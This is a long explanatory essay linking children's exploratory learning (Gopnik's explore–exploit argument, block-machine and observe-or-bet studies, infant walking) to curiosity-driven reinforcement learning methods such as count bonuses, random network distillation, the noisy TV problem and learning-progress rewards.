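The expert program in Lampinen and colleagues' recordings experimented first and collected its reward afterward. In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, Gopnik (2020) argues that human lives follow the same order, with childhood as the time for experiments.

Her argument starts from what a learner gives up by exploring. Suppose one lever on a machine pays a coin half the time. An untried lever has a one-in-five chance of paying a coin every time, and otherwise never pays. Pulling the new lever once loses 0.3 coins on average, because it pays an expected 0.2 coins instead of 0.5. If it works, the player gains an average of half a coin more on every later pull. Since the chance of that is one in five, the expected gain is 0.1 coins per later pull, and the test is worth making only if more than three pulls remain after it. Young learners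 have two reasons to explore early, because they know less to begin with and have many chances left to use what they learn.

A hungry animal may be unable to give up even a small reward to explore, so Gopnik's argument also depends on children being protected. Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about the age of seven, but children in foraging societies can't support themselves until at least 15. Adults feed them in the meantime, so a child whose experiment fails can usually still eat. Gopnik concludes that evolution could give children minds suited to broad search and adults minds suited to focused, planned action. Children benefit from their own exploration when they grow up, so nobody has to explore for someone else's sake.

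Gopnik points out that such a demanding childhood probably brings some benefit. She also notes that among birds, mammals and even insects, species with a longer immaturity tend to have relatively larger brains and to depend more on learning. But large brains may take longer to grow, or children may need the years to learn hunting and foraging from adults. Laboratory comparisons can test whether children search more broadly than adults and learn things that adults miss, but they can't settle why childhood became so long.

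### Starting hot and cooling down

Gopnik compares growing up to simulated annealing, a computer method for finding a good solution when there are too many to check. The simplest search makes a small change to its current solution, keeps the change if it helps, and repeats. It can get stuck on a solution that is better than its neighbours but much worse than a distant one. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a change for the worse. If the change lowers the score by *d*, the program accepts it with probability

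e^(−*d*/*T*)

where *T* is called the temperature. Suppose the current solution scores 6, the best one scores 10, and the only route between them goes through one that scores 3. At a temperature of 3, the program accepts the step down 37% of the times it considers it. At a temperature of 0.5, it accepts the step about once in 400 times. The program starts hot, so that it can leave poor solutions, and then cools, so that it can settle on a good one.

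Gopnik applies the comparison to ideas as well as actions. A "hot" learner would adopt an unusual causal hypothesis on slight evidence, and would waste time on many bad hypotheses.

### Paying to find out

In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, Liquin and Gopnik (2022) designed a task in which avoiding losses can lead to a false belief. Players saw 16 blocks, one at a time, with black or white stripes or spots. Placing a block on a machine earned a sticker (a star for adults) for three of the four kinds, and lost the player two for the fourth, such as white stripes. Players who left a block off the machine neither gained nor lost anything, but they also didn't learn what the block would do. Someone who sees black stripes earn a sticker and white stripes lose two may decide that all white patterns are bad. If she then avoids every white block, she will never learn that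 white spots earn a sticker.

In one experiment, 64 children aged four to seven and 45 adults chose whether to try each of the first four blocks, then guessed what it would do. The guesses of children and adults did not clearly differ, but the two groups differed greatly in whether they tried a block they expected to cause a loss.

| Age group | Estimated chance of trying a block they expected to be costly | Average final stickers or stars (all began with 4) |
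|---|---|---|
| Four to five | 76% | 8.75 |
| Six to seven | 29% | 10.53 |
| Adults | 6% | 11.16 |

The four- and five-year-olds had about ten times the adults' odds of learning the full rule. But they finished with fewer stickers than the adults, and only slightly more than the 8 they would have had by putting every block on the machine. Their advantage in learning the rule also became unclear when the researchers asked about blocks with a new background colour.

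The adults may have been too cautious even if they cared only about stars. Because three more white spotted blocks follow the first, trying the first one is worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-three chance of winning stars. A player should therefore sometimes try it even if she thinks she will probably lose stars. The adults gave only yes-or-no guesses, so it isn't clear how many of them made this mistake.

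In a further experiment, the experimenter chose which blocks people tested. After seeing all four kinds, 59% of four- and five-year-olds and 43% of adults gave the correct rule. After seeing only three kinds, as a cautious adult might, 16% of the children and 6% of the adults did. This is good evidence that the children in the earlier experiment learned more because they had tried more.

It is less clear that children tried more blocks in order to learn. The experimenter next told everyone the rule, demonstrated it, and gave them four more blocks with which they could win or lose new stickers or stars. Children still put 57% of the losing blocks on the machine, compared with 7% for adults, although there was nothing left to find out. Liquin and Gopnik suggest that children may enjoy making the machine do something, which partly makes up for the loss. If so, the 76% in the table reflects this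 enjoyment as well as curiosity.

An observe-or-bet game separates seeking information from seeking reward. On each turn, the player either watches an outcome and earns nothing, or bets on an outcome without seeing the result until later. *Children prioritize purely exploratory actions in observe-vs.-bet tasks* reports that 33 children aged five to seven watched more often than two kinds of algorithm playing the same game. They also seemed to watch more than adults had in similar games, though this is a looser comparison. A game with very lopsided odds should take fewer observations to work out, but the children watched about equally often however lopsided the odds were. They don't seem to have adjusted how much they watched to how much they needed to know.

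### Telling curiosity from noise

A child who tries many things might be curious, careless or forgetful. Forgetting probably doesn't explain the block results, because each block a child tested stayed in view on a sheet marked with a happy or sad face, but carelessness is harder to rule out.

Researchers distinguish directed exploration, which favours options the learner is uncertain about, from random exploration, which adds noise to every choice. Giron, Ciranka and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization*, use these two formulas:

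value of an option = expected reward + β × uncertainty

chance of choosing it ∝ e^(value/τ)

Here β measures directed exploration and τ, another temperature, measures random exploration. Suppose option A is known to pay 50, and B should pay about 45, give or take 10. A player with a β of 1 values B at 55, so she prefers it until she learns that it pays 45, and then goes back to A. A player with a β of 0 and a τ of 5 chooses B about 27% of the time, even after she learns exactly what it pays. Researchers therefore distinguish the two kinds of exploration by checking whether people choose a poor option less often once they know it well.

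Giron and colleagues applied this model to 281 people aged 5 to 55. Each player made 25 choices on a grid of 64 tiles, where neighbouring tiles gave similar rewards, and could choose the same tile repeatedly. Choosing at random would uncover about 21 different tiles. Five- and six-year-olds uncovered more than that, and they favoured tiles next to their last choice, so they weren't simply choosing at random. Despite this exploration, their average reward fell during the later choices, and the best tiles they found were worse than those older players found.

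Random exploration fell steeply until about age eight and directed exploration until about nine. The tendency to assume that a good tile has good neighbours increased until about 13. Giron and colleagues then had annealing-style algorithms adjust the same three settings, starting from the youngest children's values. The best algorithm followed a path much like the one from childhood to adulthood, although people diverged from it around adolescence. None of the algorithms ended up reliably better at the game than adults aged 25 to 55. The comparison with annealing therefore covers more than the decreasing randomness of children's choices, because their whole way of learning also changes quickly at first and then settles.

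The study compared different people at each age rather than following the same people as they grew. The model also predicted the youngest children's choices least well, so its split between curiosity and noise is least certain at the age that matters most for Gopnik's argument. Other studies differ on how much curiosity and noise each contribute. *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth* found no age difference in the preference for new options, which suggests that the decline is mainly in random choice. Liquin and Gopnik cite a study in which children aged 7 to 11 explored in a more directed way than adults, with no difference in randomness. *Structure inference in complex environments improves from childhood to adulthood* (2026) sums up the evidence as showing that children explore more broadly and more randomly than adults, but by middle childhood prefer options that reduce their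 uncertainty. Before middle childhood, noise probably explains a good part of the difference between children and adults.

### Play that becomes more varied

In *The elaboration of exploratory play*, Pelz and Kidd (2020) found that children's play became more varied with age, the opposite of what we would expect if exploration narrowed steadily through childhood. They gave 105 children, from just under two to just over twelve, a tablet game about cooking for monsters, with no points or goals. They recorded each child's first five minutes of actions in a text file and compressed it. Files shrank more when play was repetitive, as when a child kept picking the tomato, the carrot and the steak in the same order. Older children's files shrank less, after allowing for the number of touches, and older children also discovered more objects per touch.

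Age accounted for only 14% of the variation in this measure, which means many toddlers varied their play more than some older children did. Pelz and Kidd think limited working memory may partly explain the repetition, because a young child may need to see an effect several times to remember what caused it.

In *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* (2025), Colantonio, Bass and colleagues combined five studies of 432 children aged 3 to 11 to check whether the pattern extends beyond one game. For each action, they recorded whether the child stayed with the same item, switched to another or ended the session. With unfamiliar digital toys, older children switched more and stayed less (the correlation between age and switching was 0.29), but there was no clear age trend when children opened envelopes of small toys or chose science facts to hear. Older children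 also remembered better how the digital toys worked.

These results don't directly contradict the block experiment, in which exploring could lead to losses. Trying something despite an expected loss is different from playing in a varied way, and a child could do a lot of one and little of the other. Neither play study included adults or penalized exploring. Still, the results count against a simple decline in exploration from infancy onward, and suggest that children become better at exploring even as they become less willing to accept losses to do it.

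### Rules that adults miss

The best-known evidence that children consider a wider range of hypotheses comes from Lucas and colleagues. After seeing a conjunctive machine, participants saw ambiguous results with new objects and had to choose which of these to use to turn the machine on. Of 25 children, most of them four or five, 21 chose more than one object, while 18 of 28 university students chose only one. None of the 25 other children who had first seen a disjunctive machine chose more than one, so the children weren't just choosing several objects regardless of what they had seen.

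Gopnik reports the same difference among low-income families in Peru. She also describes a social version, in which two girls both play on a trampoline and avoid a diving board, which suggests that the trampoline is safe rather than that either girl is brave. Preschoolers explained the behaviour by the situation, but six-year-olds and adults still explained it by personality. When Gopnik and colleagues tested the ages in between, openness to the machine's unusual rule dropped at adolescence. On the social problem, however, adolescents were as flexible as preschoolers and more flexible than school-age children, so a single cooling curve can't fit both results.

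*When Younger Learners Can Be Better (or at Least More Open-Minded)* (2015) considers two possible reasons for the children's advantage: they know less, or their minds are naturally more flexible. Knowing less could be enough to explain it. Suppose the demonstrations are ten times as likely under a conjunctive rule as under a disjunctive one. An adult who gave the conjunctive rule a 2% chance beforehand should raise it to 17%, while a child who started at 20% should raise it to 71%. Both would be using Bayes' rule correctly, and neither would have searched more widely than the other.

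Lucas and colleagues' participants also watched evidence that an experimenter had chosen, so the result doesn't directly show who explores more. Adults can do much better when they run the tests themselves, as the active explorers did in the nexiom study. Those adults only had to choose between two stated rules, and no children took part, so the study doesn't show that the age difference disappears. But it limits the claim that adults miss conjunctive rules. That claim is best supported for adults who see a few demonstrations and have to think of the rule themselves.

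### Falls, and who pays for them

Exploring can hurt, but when babies learn to walk, most of their mistakes do little harm. Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012), in *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, recorded infants aged 12 to 19 months during free play. The infants averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour, or about one fall every 140 steps. New walkers covered more ground than experienced crawlers and fell about as often, so trying the new skill had little downside. Watanabe (2020), in *Common Ground*, reports from a talk by Adolph that neither baby nor caregiver reacts to 91% of falls, and that babies typically resume what they were doing within two seconds.

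Some falls are much worse. *Exploring Infant Fall Events Using Online Parenting Discussion Forums* describes a four-month-old who rolled across a room and down eight stairs while his parent put a book on a shelf. Three of the study's five stair falls involved a lapse in a caregiver's attention. Forum posts can't show how common such accidents are, because parents are more likely to write about the alarming ones. A parent who blocks the stairs but leaves the living-room floor open prevents a dangerous mistake while still allowing hundreds of minor ones.

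Children get the bumps when they explore, but adults provide most of the food, time and attention they need. A four-year-old's brain uses more than 60% of the calories the child burns at rest, compared with about 20% for an adult's. Gopnik argues that people can meet these needs because fathers, grandmothers and others share the work of raising children, which is rare among mammals.

If protection makes exploration possible, children should explore more when a caregiver is near. Gopnik describes experiments in which young rats approached a signal that led to a shock, preferring it to an uninformative one, while adult rats did the opposite. The young rats were especially likely to approach the shock signal when their mother was present, and researchers have since found that a parent's presence has a similar effect on preschoolers. Less protection may also shorten childhood. Pelz and Kidd note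 that when food is scarce, adult mice give their pups less care, and the pups leave the nest earlier and reach puberty sooner.

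## Rewards for novelty and surprise

Children, fed by adults, keep exploring without needing a prize. An artificial agent learns only from the rewards its designers provide, and in many tasks these come too rarely to teach it anything. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put an agent in a simulated maze of nine rooms. It received a reward of 1 only for reaching the room farthest from its start. With that reward alone, it never reached the room in any trial, so it had no success to learn from.

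Random moves rarely get an agent far, because they tend to cancel out. In a straight corridor, an agent that steps forward or back at random needs about *n*² steps to get *n* steps from a closed end. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) used a maze in which the best route from the farthest room to the goal takes about 350 steps. An agent moving at random would need 122,500 steps on average to get that far along a corridor, but each attempt in the maze ended after 2,100.

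Random moves do even worse when a task needs one exact sequence. In the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, a long jump can require the same action 12 times in a row, which an agent choosing at random among 14 actions would manage about once in 57 trillion attempts. (Pathak and colleagues made this easier during training by repeating each chosen action six times.)

### Counting visits

The simplest intrinsic reward is a count bonus, which is larger for states the agent has rarely visited:

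bonus = β/√N

N is the number of visits so far and β sets the size of the bonus. Some designers use 1/N instead, which fades faster. The square root makes the bonus shrink at the same rate as the agent's likely error, because if the reward in a room varies by chance, the average over N visits typically misses the true value by an amount proportional to 1/√N. Caron and colleagues note that early algorithms used this bonus to guarantee optimism about little-tried actions, which allowed researchers to prove limits on how badly the agent could do while learning.

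Suppose a robot has visited a kitchen 100 times and received 0.3 each time. It has visited the cellar once and received nothing. With β at 1, the kitchen is worth 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 and the cellar is worth 0 + 1 = 1, so the robot returns to the cellar. If it keeps finding nothing there, it leaves after its seventh visit, when the cellar's bonus has dropped to 0.38. With a 1/N bonus, it would leave after its fourth.

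Counting works only if states recur, and a robot's camera almost never takes exactly the same picture twice. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) introduced a substitute called the pseudo-count, which comes from a program that learns how probable each picture is. The program gives a picture a probability *p*, trains on that picture once, and then gives it a new probability *p*′, which *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) calls the recoding probability. If the program were simply counting, a picture it had seen *n* times out of *T* would go from *n*/*T* to (*n* + 1)/(*T* + 1). Solving these two equations for *n* gives

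pseudo-count = *p*(1 − *p*′)/(*p*′ − *p*)

If seeing a picture once more raises the probability the program assigns to it from 0.010 to 0.020, the pseudo-count is about 1. If the probability rises only to 0.011, the pseudo-count is about 10, because the program had already learned most of what it could from similar pictures.

### Paying for prediction error

A designer can also use prediction error as the intrinsic reward. The agent learns a model that predicts the result of each action, and it receives more reward when the prediction is further off. As a situation becomes familiar, the model predicts it better and the reward falls, so the agent moves on to less familiar ones.

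Predicting every pixel works badly. Pathak and colleagues give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It can't predict where each leaf will be, so its error stays high and it keeps watching, although the leaves make no difference to it. Their solution uses three neural networks:

1. An encoder, φ, turns the current picture and the next one into short lists of numbers called features.
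2. An inverse model uses the two lists to work out which action the agent took. The encoder trains along with it, so the features come to include whatever helps to identify the action, and nothing in the training favours keeping the leaves.
3. A forward model takes the current features and the action and predicts the next features, φ̂.

The reward is the forward model's squared error, scaled by a weight η:

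intrinsic reward = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(next picture) − φ(next picture)‖²

If the forward model predicts features of (0.2, 0.5) and the encoder produces (0.5, 0.9), the squared error is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. With η at 1, the agent receives half of this error, 0.125, as its reward.

Pathak and colleagues' agent got through a significant part of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* without any reward from the game. Burda and colleagues then trained agents on prediction-error rewards alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. Agents using the inverse-model features outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, and agents using a fixed random encoder did so in 70%, so learned features added little on these simple screens. In *Breakout*, the player uses a ball to knock out bricks. Each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, while losing the last life brings back the familiar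 full wall, so an agent that seeks unpredictable screens learns to keep the ball in play.

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works well here partly because game designers place new things along the path to success. In some games, the curious agents did worse than random play. In *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards*, Li (2026) compared agents trained only to seek surprise, measured as prediction error, with agents trained with no reward. The surprise-seeking agents scored higher at balancing a pole on a cart (81 against 9) but lower at driving a taxi to pick up and deliver a passenger (−1,263 against −772).

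### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave the agent something other than the future to predict. They set up a network *f* with random weights and never trained it. It turns each picture *x* into a list of arbitrary numbers. A second network, *f*̂, trains on the pictures the agent encounters and tries to reproduce those numbers. The reward is its error:

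intrinsic reward = ‖*f*̂(*x*) − *f*(*x*)‖²

The numbers have no meaning, but the second network usually reproduces them better for pictures that resemble its training data. Burda and colleagues checked this by training the second network on many handwritten zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then testing it on new examples of that digit. Its error was smaller when it had trained on more examples of the digit. The error is therefore a rough measure of unfamiliarity, and computing it doesn't require a count or a model of what actions do.

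They tested the method on six Atari games in which points are rare. The best known is *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must collect keys and avoid traps across 24 rooms to finish the first level. A player that acts at random gets out of the first room once in several million steps. In 2016, a pseudo-count agent explored 15 rooms and averaged 3,700 points.

| Game | No bonus | Prediction-error bonus | Random network distillation | Average human |
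|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| *Private Eye* | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| *Solaris* | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| *Pitfall!* | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the level. Most training runs lasted 1.97 billion frames, more than a year of continuous play at 60 frames a second. The level is hard to finish because it has six locked doors and only four single-use keys. The last two doors stand in a row, so the player must save two keys for them, leaving two easier doors shut and giving up the immediate points for opening those. The novelty bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost points.

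These scores are now out of date. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57, whose rewards included one for novelty, scored above the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set, including these six.

### The noisy TV

The score of 400 in the table is lower than the score with no bonus. Burda and colleagues had made the game slightly random, so it sometimes repeated the agent's previous action. Near a doorway, the agent could not know whether its next step would take it into the next room. The agent that earned rewards for prediction error ended up going back and forth between two rooms, because the outcome never became predictable.

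Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after an imagined agent that finds a television showing static and never leaves it. A fair coin illustrates the problem. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25 however many times the coin is tossed. Suppose the agent's reward equals its squared error, and it can also practise with a new toy on which that error starts at 1 and halves with each try. After three tries, the reward from the toy has fallen to 0.125, so the agent switches to the coin and stays there, even though it was still improving with the toy.

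In the *Large-Scale Study*, Burda and colleagues added the imagined television to their nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Without the television, agents that received both the curiosity bonus and the reward for reaching the goal usually learned to get there every time. The television slowed their learning drastically, but in some long runs they still learned to reach the goal consistently.

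### Fixes, and where they fail

Pathak and colleagues' features filter out the leaves in the breeze because the agent's actions don't affect them, but they don't filter out a television when the agent holds the remote control. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that the screen then depends on the agent's action even though nobody can predict what it will show. The inverse model can infer from a change of channel that the agent pressed the button, so the features keep information about the screen. The features may also leave out something important that the agent can't immediately affect, such as an approaching car.

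Agents rewarded using counts reliably avoided noisy televisions in small grid worlds, where even random states soon recur. Random network distillation similarly avoids the problem with the coin because the agent only needs to have seen heads before, not to predict it. A screen that never repeated itself could still attract the agent until the second network learned to match the first on such pictures in general. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) describes two further weaknesses. The method depends on a good choice of random starting weights, and its reward disappears as the second network adapts. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to correct a third weakness, an inconsistent bonus, by having the second network predict random samples instead of fixed numbers.

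Another fix trains several models and rewards the agent where they disagree:

intrinsic reward = variance of the models' predictions

Suppose three models predict that a coin has a 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 chance of landing heads. The variance of their predictions, which is the reward, is 0.06. After thousands of tosses they all predict about 0.5 and the reward is close to zero, although each model still has a squared error of 0.25 on every toss. But agreement can take time. If each model has trained on its own 25 tosses, its estimate still typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.1. Models with the same design and data can also share a mistake. If they all wrongly predict that a door won't open, the agent gets no reward for trying the handle.

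*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 intrinsic rewards in a simulated fruit fly, including disagreement, prediction error and random network distillation. The method that best matched real flies' turning and brain activity rewards the agent for learning a set of clearly different behaviours. A reward that helps an agent explore a game therefore needn't resemble what motivates an animal.

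Theodore Tinker, Kenji Doya and Jun Tani instead reward changes in the agent's hidden state, which is its running summary of its situation. They set out this approach in *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (2024). The agent's model forms a belief about the hidden state before each observation and revises it afterward:

intrinsic reward = D(revised belief ‖ earlier belief)

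D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the observation leaves the belief unchanged and grows with the size of the revision. Static on a screen doesn't help predict what comes next, so a well-trained model can leave it out of the hidden state. The belief then barely changes, even though the pixels remain unpredictable. Li reports that Tinker and colleagues found this reward more robust to noisy observations than prediction error.

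It should still fail when the randomness affects what happens next. If a coin toss decides which of two doors opens, a good model has to keep track of the coin. Before each toss it gives heads and tails an equal chance, and afterward it is certain, so every toss pays 1 bit however many the agent has seen. (A further fix rewards a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. Pathak and colleagues knew of no practical way to measure this.)

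### Robots that learn commands

In *Curiosity-Driven Co-Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025, published in *Science Advances* in 2026), Tinker, Doya and Tani used the hidden-state reward to teach simulated robots to follow commands. Each robot had two wheels, a jointed arm, touch sensors and a low-resolution camera. There were 180 commands, such as "push left magenta dumbbell", and each combined one of six actions, one of six colours and one of five shapes. The researchers trained the robots on 60 commands and tested them on the other 120.

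On each trial, the robot had 30 steps to carry out a command in an arena with two objects. Whenever it completed any of the six actions, a second voice named what it had done, even if the command was for something else. The robot could therefore learn what a push was called even if it had pushed something for no reason.

The total reward had three parts:

total reward = task reward + Σ η × D + α × randomness of the robot's movements

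The sum includes the belief change for each sense, weighted by η. The weight was 0.03 for vision, 1 for touch, 1 for the position and movement of the arm, and 0.3 for the voice that named the robot's actions. The researchers set all four weights to zero in a comparison group. Each group had ten robots.

After 60,000 trials, the curious robots succeeded on 85.1% of the commands they had never trained on. The robots without curiosity reached 80.8% after 120,000 trials. The curiosity reward therefore made learning about twice as fast, but the robots could learn without it. According to *Success rate of robots with and without curiosity* (2026), from the team's own institute, OIST in Okinawa, the gains were especially large for complex actions such as pushing.

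The experiment can't show what the reward for random movement contributed, because both groups received it. Tinker and colleagues conclude that curiosity and random movement work well together, but this comparison doesn't fully support that. The predictive model probably mattered too. A conventional agent without one succeeded on almost none of the new commands, although its network was also smaller.

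Curiosity also did not make up for a small vocabulary. With four actions, four colours and three shapes, success on new commands was only 29%. The test measured whether the robots could act on new combinations of 17 familiar words and phrases. This is narrower than "what appears to be a genuine understanding of language", which OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language* reports that the curious robots reached. The same press release reports that robots knocked objects over midway through training, though no command required it. The reward should produce this behaviour, since a falling object changes the robot's beliefs more than one that stays put.

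### Bonuses that don't fade

A curiosity bonus can lead a robot to knock things over, which is useful during training but a nuisance once the robot is finished. A bonus that stays high can also change which policy is best. Suppose an agent is 50 steps from a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, and the discount per step, γ, is 0.99. Going to the goal is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. The agent could instead watch a coin that gives a curiosity bonus of 0.25η at every step, where η scales the bonus. Watching it forever is worth 0.25η/(1 − 0.99), or 25η. If η is 0.03, that comes to 0.75, so the best policy is never to go to the goal.

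If the coin's bonus shrank by 10% at each step, watching it would be worth only about 0.07, and the agent would go to the goal. Caron and colleagues prove that rewards for information gain also shrink, approaching zero as the agent becomes certain about its surroundings. Reducing η during training can have the same effect, but the designer has to guess how long exploration will take. If the bonus fades before the agent has found the goal, the agent again has no reward to learn from.

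A novelty bonus can also distort behaviour if the end of a game cuts off all future novelty rewards. The agent may then avoid a risky jump that could lead to a new room. Burda and colleagues therefore let the novelty reward carry on into the next game. They didn't do the same for points, because an agent could then collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and collect it again.

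## Learning progress and self-chosen goals

A bonus for prediction error can hold an agent in front of a noisy TV, because its error there never falls. In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the fall in error instead. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, a group that includes Schmidhuber, describe this as a shift from what surprises an agent to what it is beginning to understand. In a simple version, the agent records its errors at each activity and compares two stretches of the record:

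learning progress = average error over an earlier window − average error over the latest window

Suppose a robot has four things to do and notes how often its predictions are wrong.

| Activity | Wrong in the earlier 100 tries | Wrong in the latest 100 tries | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening and closing its mouth (mastered) | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Batting a hanging toy (learnable) | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
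| Calling a coin toss (random) | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Guessing where a bouncing ball will stop (too hard for now) | 95% | 94% | 1 point |

A robot that seeks prediction error would choose the ball, while one that seeks learning progress would bat the toy. If its error with the toy keeps halving every 100 tries, its progress drops to 20 points, then 10, then 5. After 600 more tries, its progress falls below the 1 point it would make with the ball, so it moves on. If batting has taught it something about how objects move, it will now improve faster with the ball than before, but it can discover this only by trying the ball again from time to time.

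The robot's measured progress on the coin won't stay at exactly zero, because luck alone typically moves the share of wrong calls up or down by about 7 percentage points between two windows of 100 tosses. Once the robot has stopped improving at the toy, the coin can therefore briefly look like the best thing to practise. Windows of 10,000 tosses would cut this variation to 0.7 points, but the robot would then take much longer to notice that it had mastered the toy.

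Schmidhuber's idea also has a version that pays for each observation separately. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, write it as

intrinsic reward = log P(observation, after learning from it) − log P(observation, before learning from it)

If a robot's model gave an observation a one-in-four chance beforehand and would give it a one-in-two chance after learning from it, the reward is 1 bit. A robot that already knows a coin is fair gives heads the same chance before and after, so it gets no reward. The program has to update its model after each observation and then check the prediction again, which Elmoznino and colleagues consider too much computation at scale. Comparing windows takes less computation, but the designer has to decide which experiences belong to the same activity. If the robot kept a single record for everything,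 it could be rewarded for progress when it watched static and then a blank wall, because its error would fall even though it had learned nothing.

### The Playground Experiment

In 2007, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner let a robot work out these divisions for itself. They put a Sony robot dog on a baby's play mat with toys, including one it could bite and one it could hit, without specifying which action suited which toy. The dog could turn its head, strike with a foreleg and bite, and it could sense whether a toy was in view, in its mouth or swinging.

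The program stored each experience as a record of what the robot sensed, what it did and what it sensed next. At first all the records belonged to one region. When a region filled up, the program split it in two so that the outcomes within each half were as similar as possible. One split might separate bites from blows, and a later one might separate bites aimed at a toy from bites at empty air. Each region had its own predictor and record of errors. The robot usually chose an action from the region where its error was falling fastest, and occasionally acted at random.

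The robot's behaviour developed in an order that nobody had programmed. After moving randomly for a short time, it focused on one kind of action at a time, regardless of where the toys were. It then started acting towards the toys, often in the wrong way, such as biting at the one it could only hit. Finally, it bit the toy it could bite and hit the other. proto.life's *curious robots will teach us about ourselves* (2017) describes a robot dog of this kind trying out a limb a few times before turning its head and crying out.

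This convincingly shows that a reward for progress can lead from simple activities to harder ones. But the designers chose only three kinds of action and a few simple sensors for the robot. A camera image would give the program far more ways to divide up its experience, most of them useless. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) names noisy errors in sensor readings as the main difficulty with the approach.

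### Goals a robot sets for itself

Researchers also reward competence progress, which is improvement at achieving a goal, because a robot can learn to predict how its throws will miss without learning to hit a target. Suppose a robot arm can reach for a cup on any of three shelves. In its last two sets of 20 attempts at each shelf, it succeeded 19 times in both sets at the bottom, 4 times and then 9 at the middle, and never at the top. It should practise on the middle shelf, where it is improving. It is making no progress at the other two, and won't make any at the top until another skill helps it succeed there for the first time.

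Cédric Colas and colleagues (2019) gave a simulated arm several kinds of goal, such as reaching a point, pushing a cube and stacking one cube on another. Their agent favoured the kinds of goal on which its success rate was changing fastest, whether rising or falling, so it also returned to skills it was losing.

The designers of that arm still decided what kinds of goal there were. Gershman asks how an agent could generate its own, and sets out what a rule for choosing them should do. It should lead the agent to many different goals and drop each one once the agent has achieved it. It should also be hard to cheat, since an agent that can define its own rewards might simply declare every situation perfect. His proposal is expected prediction error, which here means error about reward rather than about what the agent will see:

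worth of a goal = reward the agent would get by pursuing it − reward it currently expects

Suppose a robot can cross a room, climb onto a box or try to fly, and each goal is worth the amount by which its reward exceeds what the robot expects. Crossing the room will earn 0.9 and the robot expects 0.9, so that goal is worth nothing. Flying is also worth nothing, because it will earn 0 and the robot expects 0. Climbing the box would earn 0.6 but the robot expects only 0.2, so that goal is worth 0.4. Its value falls to zero once the robot has learned to climb and expects 0.6. The robot would gain nothing by declaring every situation perfect, because it would then expect perfection too. The measure counts only rewards that are better than expected. Gershman argues that an agent drawn to any surprise, good or bad, might spend much of its time in situations that turn out worse than it expected.

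A robot that knew it could earn 0.6 on the box would already expect 0.6, so earning it would be no surprise. The robot has to guess which goals will surprise it, and Gershman acknowledges that he has not yet turned the idea into a practical algorithm. He applies it to the children who jumped for pencils high on a wall when others were within easy reach, suggesting that a child learns something about how well she can jump by jumping. The idea fits some adults' goals less easily. Gershman mentions Bruce Masters, who in 2014 held the record for most pubs visited, with 46,495. By then, visiting another pub is unlikely to have surprised him much, though the record may have.

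### What infants, children and adults choose

Babies can't do much to a machine, but they choose what to look at and when to stop. Altmann et al. (2024) describe studies in which infants were most likely to stay with moderately complex sequences, and turned away from those that were too predictable or impossible to learn. A learner seeking progress would make the same choices. *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity in Early Childhood* illustrates how seeking only surprise would differ, with the example of a child who gets stuck watching the random pattern of raindrops.

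In 2026 Francesco Poli of the University of Cambridge and colleagues tested the idea more directly, on 275 infants aged 8 to 15 months. According to Infobae, the infants watched coloured shapes appear on a screen in positions that followed learnable patterns, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. When an infant's rate of learning fell below her own average, she tended to look away. No one can observe learning directly, so the result depends partly on how well the researchers estimated it.

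Expected information gain could explain much of the same behaviour as learning progress. Raz, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *A stimulus-computable rational model of visual habituation in infants and adults*, found that it predicts how long both infants and adults keep looking. Learning progress measures how much the learner has recently improved, while expected information gain measures how much the learner might learn from the next look. The two differ when a child who knows one tune by heart sees someone put a new disc in the music box. She has made no recent progress, but she has plenty to learn from the next few seconds. When a sequence simply becomes familiar, both measures fall, so an infant who looks away could be responding to either.

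Poli and colleagues then trained artificial neural networks on 20 tasks, building the infants' habit into some of the networks. These curious networks switched tasks when their learning slowed below a threshold, while the others switched at random. Both kinds mastered the training tasks, but the curious ones did better on new problems. The researchers also laid out each network in three-dimensional space and penalised long connections, because these use more of a brain's resources. Networks with both curiosity and this penalty developed densely connected clusters with links between them. The penalty alone didn't produce such a complex arrangement.

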